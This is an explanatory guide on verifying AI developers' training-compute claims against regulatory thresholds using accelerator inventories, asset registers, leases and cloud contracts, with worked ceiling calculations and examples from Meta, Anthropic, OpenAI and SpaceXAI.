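# Checking training compute claims against accelerator inventories and asset registers

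## What a training compute claim says and what hardware records can test

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an AI model. Developers report figures for it to regulators, investors and the public. Outsiders can rarely observe the computation, but they can sometimes see company records of the chips, such as purchase orders, invoices, asset registers, lease contracts and lists of serial numbers. From these, an auditor can work out how much computing the hardware could have done and compare that with the developer's figure.

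The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, sets out the case for verification through hardware in its short brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of an advanced model for another party, but an inspector can count the physical chips in large data centres. The Board also holds that developers' self-reports do not replace outside checks.

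### Accelerators, FLOP and training runs

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. A training run is the computation that produces one model. Developers train models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

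Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviations look alike. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator with a theoretical peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks.

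The manufacturer's figure is the chip's peak throughput. Training runs achieve only a share of it, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

### Who states a figure, and why

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such a model as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate total training compute before the large run begins, report it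 in FLOP to two significant figures, and describe how they arrived at it.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act but not that article. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

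Training compute above 10^25 FLOP is no longer limited to a few very large models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, including two above 10^26 FLOP. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

California uses the higher figure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, and a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An analysis for the California Assembly says large developers must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic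 risks and a transparency report for each released model, while those that meet only the compute threshold must publish a high-level report.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a further bill meant to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). President Biden's executive order, now defunct, required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

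Other statements are voluntary. Some developers give no FLOP figure but publish chip-hours in a model card, the document that accompanies a release. The European Commission converted one such figure, 370,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for a language model, to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation.

### What the figure counts

Two honest people can give different compute totals for the same model, depending on which work they count. Pre-training is the main run on a large body of data. Post-training is everything done afterwards to improve the model, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning. Developers may also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

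Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that leaving out fine-tuning changed little, because it usually added around 1% to the total and 14% in the largest case they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now. In a later article, the research organisation Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team estimated that compute for reasoning training (post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length) had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. They also estimated that generating synthetic data for one Microsoft model, phi-4, took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, and noted that the EU counts this compute while the Biden order did not.

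Under the EU rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. The European Commission exempts safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments, the training of reward models (auxiliary models that score outputs during reinforcement learning), and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. All of this exempt work runs on accelerators, but providers don't have to include it in the reported figure.

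Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on post-training and 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The two training stages add up to 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The EU's rule also counts the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. An auditor who hasn't checked which definition the developer used may accuse it of lying when it only counted differently.

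### Three kinds of claim

The claim "this run used X" gives a single figure, which may be too high or too low. An EU notification makes this kind of claim. The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a provider that reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP has in effect stated a range from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Checking the figure more precisely than that is useful only if the developer has promised more precision.

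"No run of ours exceeded X" covers every training run the developer has done, including those it never mentioned. Companies often make this claim by silence: a developer that offers general-purpose models in the EU and has not notified the Commission of any is implying that all of them fall below 10^25 FLOP. The claim needs to specify which companies "ours" includes and what dates it covers. It also needs to cover models kept in-house, since Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still fall under the AI Act. For example, a developer could truthfully report 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a small released model distilled from its own larger model, but if the larger model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim "no run of ours exceeded 10^25" would be false.

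A claim that a training run used "at least X" compute sets a minimum. A developer might make this claim to show investors or customers that it is among the leaders, which gives it an incentive to exaggerate. Near a legal threshold, a developer usually has an incentive to understate its compute, because a lower number means fewer legal duties.

### The records and who holds them

No single document lists every accelerator a developer could have used. The useful documents come from different departments and companies, which adds to their value because a false entry in one may conflict with the others.

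| Record | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buyer's commitment to buy a stated quantity of a product at a stated price. It predates delivery, and the buyer may later cancel or change it. | The buyer's purchasing department and the seller |
| Invoice | The seller's bill, with quantities, product names, prices and dates. | The buyer's accounts department and the seller |
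| Fixed-asset register | The company's list of its long-lived equipment, with the cost, date, location and status of each item. | The owner's finance department; its auditors can inspect it |
| Depreciation schedule | The spread of each asset's cost over its useful life, starting on the day it is ready for use. | The owner's finance department and auditors |
| Lease schedule | The equipment a lease covers, with the start date, length and payments. | The company leasing the equipment out and the one using it |
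| Serial-number list | Identifiers for individual servers or chips. | The manufacturer, the server supplier, and the owner or data-centre operator |

Developers often use accelerators they do not own. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have almost no accelerators in its own asset register, because they are listed in the cloud company's. A register that lists few accelerators therefore does not establish that the developer had little compute.

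### Capacity and use

All six records help establish what the hardware could do, but they give almost no information about how it was used. The register entry for a chip used for three months to train a model can be identical to the entry for one used to answer customers' questions. An auditor can use these records to calculate a compute ceiling, which is the most training compute that a given set of accelerators could have done in a given period. The ceiling is the number of chips times their peak throughput times the seconds available. A claimed run that exceeds the ceiling did not take place on that hardware, though a run below it might have.

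If a developer's records list 500 Nvidia H100s, all available for the same 90 days, the chips could supply at most about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using the H100 speed in the Commission's guidelines (989 trillion FLOP per second). If the developer has told investors that it trained a model on these chips in those 90 days with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim is nearly eight times that ceiling. Better engineering cannot explain the gap, because the ceiling already assumes that every chip ran at full speed every second. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would roughly double the H100's peak throughput, but the claim would still be about four times too high, so either the developer had other hardware or the claimed figure is wrong.

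The same inventory of 500 chips can also confirm, without training logs, a developer's claim that it stayed below a threshold. Suppose the developer tells a regulator that no run in those 90 days exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Even at 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the claim is true if the list of chips is complete and each run started from scratch. The inventory could not confirm the same claim without an end date, because even at 16-bit speed the 500 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP after about 234 days.

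With 10,000 H100s, the ceiling for 90 days rises to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a run of 10^25 would take only 13% of it. The records are then consistent with either no runs above the threshold or several. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 for a run that used 4 × 10^25 would also pass the test. Records are usually this inconclusive for the largest developers. They are more likely to settle a "no run exceeded" claim for a company with a modest fleet, and there may be a fair number of those given how low the EU threshold now is.

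Incomplete hardware records are also a bigger problem when checking for understatement than for overstatement. A developer accused of overstating its compute has good reason to produce further records, since more chips would raise the ceiling on what it could have used. If it cannot find any, that counts against it. A developer that wants to understate has reason to withhold records, and one undisclosed cluster is enough to invalidate a proof that a large run was impossible. One way to keep capacity out of the records, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board points to, is to rent it from a data centre in another jurisdiction. An auditor can therefore often reject an inflated claim using the developer's own records, but needs some assurance that those records are complete before accepting a low one.

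## Turning a list of accelerators into a compute ceiling

The example of 500 H100s needed only one multiplication, because the chips were all the same model and worked for the same 90 days. Most fleets contain several types of chip that came into service at different times. The general formula treats each batch separately and adds up the results:

compute ceiling = sum over all batches of (number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × seconds in service)

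A batch is a group of identical chips that started work on the same day. Setting utilisation to 100% gives the ceiling at peak, as in the 500-chip example. A lower utilisation gives an estimate of the compute the chips would probably have delivered.

If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, they can do at most 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, which is ordinary for a large training run, they would do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Most mistakes in this calculation come from the inputs, not the arithmetic.

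### Counting chips and identifying them

Inventory records may count servers, racks or parts of a chip instead of whole chips. A standard H100 server holds eight GPUs, and the most common rack for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation holds 72. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a shipment figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI interprets as 6 million dies, or 3 million GPUs. An auditor who mistook dies for GPUs would calculate a compute ceiling twice as high as it should be.

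The exact product matters too. The H100 and the H20 are both Nvidia Hopper chips, but the H20 is a heavily downgraded version for the Chinese market, so a register entry reading "Hopper server" is too vague. Packaging makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% faster than standalone B200s and B300s. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more memory, so an auditor can give both the same peak speed.

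### Number precision and "sparse" speeds

Chips can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode, which is at least twice as fast as their 8-bit mode.

The extra operations from a shorter format all count towards the legal threshold, because the European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the same advice in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities.

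If the developer can show which precision it used, for example with the run's configuration files, the auditor should use the peak for that precision. Otherwise, the auditor needs to assume the fastest format the chip offers to get a safe ceiling. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, described 16 bits as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8 bits as promising. For chips that run jobs in several formats at once, they recommend assuming the shortest format and accepting that the total may be too high. For H100s, that means using the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. On Blackwell chips, a 4-bit ceiling may be so high that it rules out very little, so it is worth pressing the developer for the configuration files first.

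Vendors often advertise another doubled figure, "with sparsity". It applies to models in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which lets the chip skip the multiplications by zero and finish in about half the time. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero parameters, so a ceiling should use the ordinary "dense" speed. On an H100 data sheet, 1,979 trillion operations per second can be either the 8-bit dense speed or the 16-bit sparse speed, and an auditor needs to check which one is meant.

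### Utilisation

Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%.

There are two common ways to measure utilisation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when needed. Hardware utilisation includes this recomputation, while model utilisation leaves it out. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, gives 57.8% hardware utilisation and 46.2% model utilisation for PaLM, a language model that Google trained on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation from training compute, so an auditor checking a reported total needs model utilisation. Using hardware utilisation instead would make PaLM's total 25% too high.

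The "GPU utilisation" that common monitoring tools display usually measures how much of the time a chip was doing anything at all, so it can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 40% of peak throughput.

Utilisation must also be multiplied by the same peak it was calculated from. An H100 performing 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second is at 40% of its 8-bit peak and 81% of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the correct rate, but multiplying 40% by the 16-bit peak gives half of it.

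### Chips that arrive during the period

A chip adds to the ceiling only once it is ready for use, and the usual evidence for that is the in-service date in the fixed-asset register. If the 100,000 H100s arrived at a steady rate over the 90 days, the average chip would be available for 45 days, and the ceiling at peak throughput would fall from 7.7 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Timing matters even more when the inventory mixes chip types, because the newest chips are usually the fastest. Suppose a developer has 10,000 A100s for all 90 days and adds 10,000 H100s for the last 30. At 312 trillion FLOP per second each, the A100s could supply 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The H100s could supply 2.6 × 10^25, for a total of 5.0 × 10^25. An auditor who averaged the two speeds and applied the result to all 20,000 chips for the full 90 days would get 1.0 × 10^26, about twice the correct figure.

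Erben and colleagues note that leading training runs usually last two to four months and that a run longer than a year is unlikely. If a developer doesn't give a run's start and end dates, a year is therefore a reasonable upper limit on its length.

### The European Commission's method

The Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute from hardware with almost the same formula:

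C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput of each chip and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period in which the number was constant and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. This average would give the correct answer for the A100s and H100s above if the provider splits the calculation at day 60. It assumes that both types achieve the same utilisation, but an auditor with separate figures for each type need not assume this.

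One of the Commission's worked examples is an image-generation model that took 200,000 A100-hours. With a rounded peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

A provider knows which chips it used for a run and for how long, so it can use the formula to estimate that run's compute. An auditor has a list of all the chips the provider could have used and has to assume that any of them might have been part of the run, so the auditor's calculation gives an upper limit on the run's compute.

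Providers can also estimate compute from the model's design. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by this method.

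This gives an auditor a check on the developer's figure that doesn't depend on utilisation. Erben and colleagues present a comparison of 23 models in which the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They still prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design or the size of its training dataset.

### What a ceiling can prove

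No training run gets close to the ceiling calculated from peak throughput, so if a claim exceeds it, the claimed figure is wrong, the list of chips is incomplete, or the auditor used the wrong peak.

Even so, data-sheet peaks are only approximate limits. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training language models with consumer graphics cards, reports that two such cards beat their official peaks by about 3% and 8% in tests, while the L40S, a data-centre chip, reached only three quarters of its peak. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 trillion FLOP per second as the fastest achievable speed for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. That is 80% of the official 16-bit peak, so a ceiling based on the official peak is already generous for H100s. For a fleet of consumer cards, adding 10% to the ceiling would be sensible.

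A ceiling at 40% utilisation is much weaker evidence than a ceiling at peak, because a good engineering team can beat it. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP per second on each H100, or 56% of peak. Suppose a company with 2,500 H100s says it did no training run above 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day period. Its chips could have done only 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but 1.1 × 10^25 at 56%, so an auditor can't clear the company on the 40% figure. Auditors should use the ceiling at peak to check any claim that a developer stayed below a threshold.

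The lower ceiling is still useful for deciding which claims need more evidence. For example, a claim of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the 100,000 H100s over 90 days is below the peak ceiling of 7.7 × 10^26 but would require 65% utilisation. That is above the usual range, so the auditor should ask how the developer achieved it. Training in 8 bits would be a good explanation, since the claimed total is only 32% of the 8-bit peak. The auditor could confirm this from the training configuration, though not from the asset register.

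### Working backwards from a threshold

It is often quicker to calculate how long a given cluster would need to reach a threshold. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s perform about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 16 bits, so they would need 15.4 million seconds, or about 179 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. At peak throughput they would need 71 days. A developer claiming to have done 10^26 FLOP on them in 60 days must have used 8-bit arithmetic or more chips. A claim of 100 days implies 71% utilisation at 16 bits, which is possible but hard to believe for a run of that size.

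The same calculation gives the number of chips needed to reach a threshold in a fixed time. For 90 days, the approximate numbers of H100s are:

| Training compute | 16 bits, 40% utilisation | 16 bits, at peak | 8 bits, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,250 | 1,300 | 650 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 32,500 | 13,000 | 6,500 |

A developer with access to fewer than about 650 H100s and no other accelerators could not have reached the EU threshold within 90 days at either precision. Doubling the time halves the number of chips needed.

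### Checking the formula against published runs

Developers seldom publish enough to check the formula on a real run, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters. Its figures are still a good test.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes training on up to 16,384 H100s. Each chip performed 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second depending on the stage of training, or 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak. Training used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, equivalent to running all 16,384 chips for 78 days. At peak, those hours would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so average utilisation over the recorded hours was about 35%.

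The average is lower than the technical report's 38% to 43% partly because that range applies only while training is running. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch, most of them unexpected hardware or software failures. It still kept useful training time above 90%, but 40% utilization for 90% of the time averages only 36%. The average also depends on how FLOP are counted. Erben and colleagues' more detailed total of 4.06 × 10^25 includes operations that the simple formula ignores, which raises the average to 37%.

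An auditor with only the chip-hours and an assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% above 3.8 × 10^25 and good enough for most purposes. The 50% in the Commission's examples would give 5.5 × 10^25. That is 44% too high and roughly at the limit of the permitted 30% error, which the guidelines measure from the reported estimate. For a run this large, 50% looks optimistic. An auditor could also easily use the wrong number of hours, since Meta's model card includes a combined total of 39.3 million for three models.

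An auditor may also need to know the model's design, as a more recent disclosure shows. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* for its first open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 23.4 billion of 501.3 billion.

Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An auditor who mistakenly used all 501.3 billion parameters would get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the model was at about seven times the threshold.

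The reinforcement learning that followed is much harder to estimate. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it used about 10,500 GB300s over four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours if they all ran throughout. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the closely related GB200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100. Assuming the same for the GB300, the chips could have done at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits. The real figure must be well below that, because much of this training consists of generating text, which usually uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. But just over a tenth of the peak would take Beam's total past 10^25, if all of the text generation counts. At 8 bits, half that share would be enough. To determine whether Beam passed the threshold, an auditor would need Reflection's own logs for the reinforcement learning, because the number of chips and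 the dates are not enough, and a utilisation figure borrowed from pre-training would be little more than a guess.

### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents to get a single number for its size. Each chip counts as its peak speed divided by the H100's at the same precision. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds by default, so Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and a GB200 counts as 2.53. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each Trainium2 as a full H100 would overstate the site's capacity by about half.

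For chips that double their speed when going from 16 bits to 8, as the H100 does, converting to H100 equivalents gives about the same result at either precision. Some chips, such as Google's TPU v4, don't speed up. Its peak is 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, so ten thousand of them are worth about 2,780 H100s at 16 bits but only 1,390 at 8 bits. If one supplier's list is converted at 16 bits and another's at 8, their sum has no clear meaning.

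An auditor can also make mistakes when converting H100-equivalents back into FLOP. The 10,000 TPUs can perform at most 2.75 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 2,780 times the H100's 16-bit speed or 1,390 times its 8-bit speed. Multiplying 2,780 by the 8-bit speed doubles the ceiling, so the auditor could accept an inflated claim. If the auditor instead multiplies 1,390 by the 16-bit speed, the ceiling is half what it should be, which could lead them to reject an accurate claim or clear a developer that crossed a threshold.

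The safest course is to keep the original chip counts and calculate the ceiling from each chip's peak throughput. If a supplier or analyst provides only H100-equivalents, the auditor should ask for the precision and the conversion factor for each type of chip before using the figures.

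## Deciding whose hardware counts: affiliates, leases and cloud contracts

The ceiling formula takes the number of chips as given, but many developers run mostly on chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

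Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, shows the gap. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.9 billion.

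Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the usual price of an Nvidia GB200 at under $50,000, including networking. At $50,000 each, the full $482 million would have bought about 9,600 GB200s, or 24,400 H100-equivalents, which is 2% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Running for 90 days at peak 8-bit throughput, 24,400 H100-equivalents could do at most 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while 1.19 million could do 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. An auditor who counted only the owned chips would therefore reject a truthful claim of 10^27 FLOP.

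A training compute claim should be checked against the developer's fleet, which is every accelerator it can use, whoever owns it. To list the fleet, an auditor first has to define the perimeter of legal entities, sites and contracts whose hardware counts as available to the developer.

### How each form of access appears in the accounts

The same 10,000 chips can appear in a developer's books as equipment, as a lease or only as a monthly bill.

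| Form of access | Who normally lists the chips as equipment | What the developer's own accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company's fleet | The parent | Perhaps an internal charge, perhaps nothing |
| Finance lease | The developer, as a leased asset | A leased asset and a debt, then amortisation and interest |
| Operating lease | The leasing company | A leased asset and a debt, then a single lease cost |
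| Joint venture or special-purpose company | The venture, or whichever company's accounts include it | Lease payments, guarantees, sometimes an investment |
| Cloud rental | The cloud company | An operating expense, with future commitments in the notes |
| Own chips in another company's building | The developer | Equipment at an outside address, plus hosting fees |

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) mostly use chips that their parent companies bought, so the auditor has to start from the parent's register and subtract the chips the parent uses for other work.

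Under US accounting rules, a lease longer than a year puts a "right-of-use asset" on the user's balance sheet, a dollar value for the right to use the equipment. A finance lease is close to a purchase, for example because it covers most of the chips' useful life, and the leasing company usually takes the chips off its own books. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rental, and the leasing company keeps the chips on its books and depreciates them. The user's balance sheet doesn't show the number of chips under either kind of lease, so the auditor has to get it from the lease schedule. Companies can leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, so a developer could lease chips for a 90-day training run without recording any asset.

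Large commitments can overstate the hardware a company has available. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and would begin between 2026 and 2028. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. None of this hardware adds to a ceiling on training compute until Anthropic can use it. An auditor also cannot simply add up the commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

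A cloud contract usually counts as a service, because the supplier decides which machines to provide, so the customer records an expense and no equipment. If a company both owns and rents chips, its accounts will reflect both. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended listing document, GPU depreciation in the AI business's research spending rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, while infrastructure and cloud computing expenses rose by $1.44 billion. The depreciation relates to chips on SpaceX's books. Some of the increase in infrastructure and cloud expenses relates to chips on other companies' books, though that line also covers infrastructure SpaceX runs itself. Using these and other figures, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI was plausibly spending $1 billion to $2 billion a year on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100s for a year.

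Even a developer whose asset register lists many accelerators may have trained the model in question on hardware it doesn't own. xAI was unusual among specialist AI developers in owning most of the compute it used, but it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that belonged to Oracle.

### Joint ventures, special-purpose companies and hosted chips

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows why an ownership percentage is a poor guide to capacity. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture developing the campus and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). But Meta has agreed to lease all of the facilities once construction is complete, initially for four years with options to extend, so it would be wrong to count only a fifth of the computing there as Meta's. Meta has also guaranteed part of the campus's value for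 the first 16 years in case it leaves.

The venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Bloomberg Law's description doesn't mention chips, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the venture owns them and would look first in Meta's own register.

The chips at Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, are part of the site's financing. xAI and outside investors own the site jointly, although Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes more than $20 billion of lease obligations for AI equipment between xAI-linked subsidiaries and Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

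Some of these were sale-and-leaseback deals, in which a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. According to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, SpaceX's auditor, PwC, required it to record about $9 billion of the obligations as debt. The subsidiary had kept operational control of the GPUs, and Valor was in effect a lender with the chips as security. Accountants call this a failed sale-leaseback, and the seller keeps the equipment on its books as if no sale had happened. An auditor who added Valor's list of leased chips to SpaceX's register would therefore count those chips twice.

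OpenAI uses the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, through at least two layers of other companies. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware. As far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI has no stake in the site.

Reported orders are a poor substitute for Oracle's records. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. Epoch AI could not reconcile the two figures, because that many chips should cost about $20 billion. It suggests that the $40 billion may include a later expansion or other equipment. The reported order was also much larger than the hardware in place in March 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what 400,000 GB200s would provide.

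Anthropic's orders for Google's TPUs raise a different problem, because the company that orders chips may not end up owning them. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom, Google's design partner. Broadcom's chief executive later spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, assuming each needs about 1,700 watts including its share of the supporting equipment. Each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, so these chips would add the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

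In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, later put the special-purpose company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. capefearadvisors had to piece the details together from four other companies' filings. An auditor would need to establish whether these TPUs are the chips Anthropic had ordered. If so, the purchase orders, the special-purpose company's register and Anthropic's lease schedule all describe the same hardware, and adding them together would count 600,000 chips as 1.8 million.

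Anthropic doesn't run all of its new buildings itself. Its filing lists Fluidstack as a provider of data-centre development and operations. So even when Anthropic owns the chips, its asset register may list them at another company's address.

### Drawing the perimeter by control of use

Legal title determines who can sell a chip. For a compute ceiling, what matters is who could have run a training job on it during the period of the claim. An auditor can work this out as follows:

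1. List the companies the claim covers. Add the developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, and any joint venture or special-purpose company that holds equipment for them.

2. List every arrangement that gave any of these companies computing capacity in the period. Lease schedules, cloud invoices and purchase commitments are the obvious sources. Guarantees are worth reading too: Anthropic guaranteed a data-centre provider's power contract for up to $500 million, which is a good reason to ask what it uses that provider for.

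3. Read each contract to find out who chose the work the chips did. If the developer could have used them for training, count all of them, whatever its share in the owner. Chips that the developer actually used to serve customers still count if it could have switched them to training.

4. Subtract chips that the developer or its parent rented to others.

5. Give each batch a start and end date based on when the developer had access. The signing date is usually too early.

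6. Mark the doubtful batches and calculate the ceiling with and without them.

If the claim is that no run exceeded a threshold, and the ceiling is below that threshold even with every doubtful batch included, the auditor can leave the contracts for those batches alone. If including one batch pushes the ceiling over the threshold, the auditor should read that batch's contract closely. Any doubtful batch should stay in the ceiling until there is good evidence for leaving it out.

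The hardest hardware to assign is what a cloud company uses to run another developer's models for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's high estimate puts this capacity at about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to about 2.2 million. OpenAI doesn't pay for this capacity and may have no power to move it to research. If the contract confirms that OpenAI has no such power, the capacity shouldn't count as OpenAI's.

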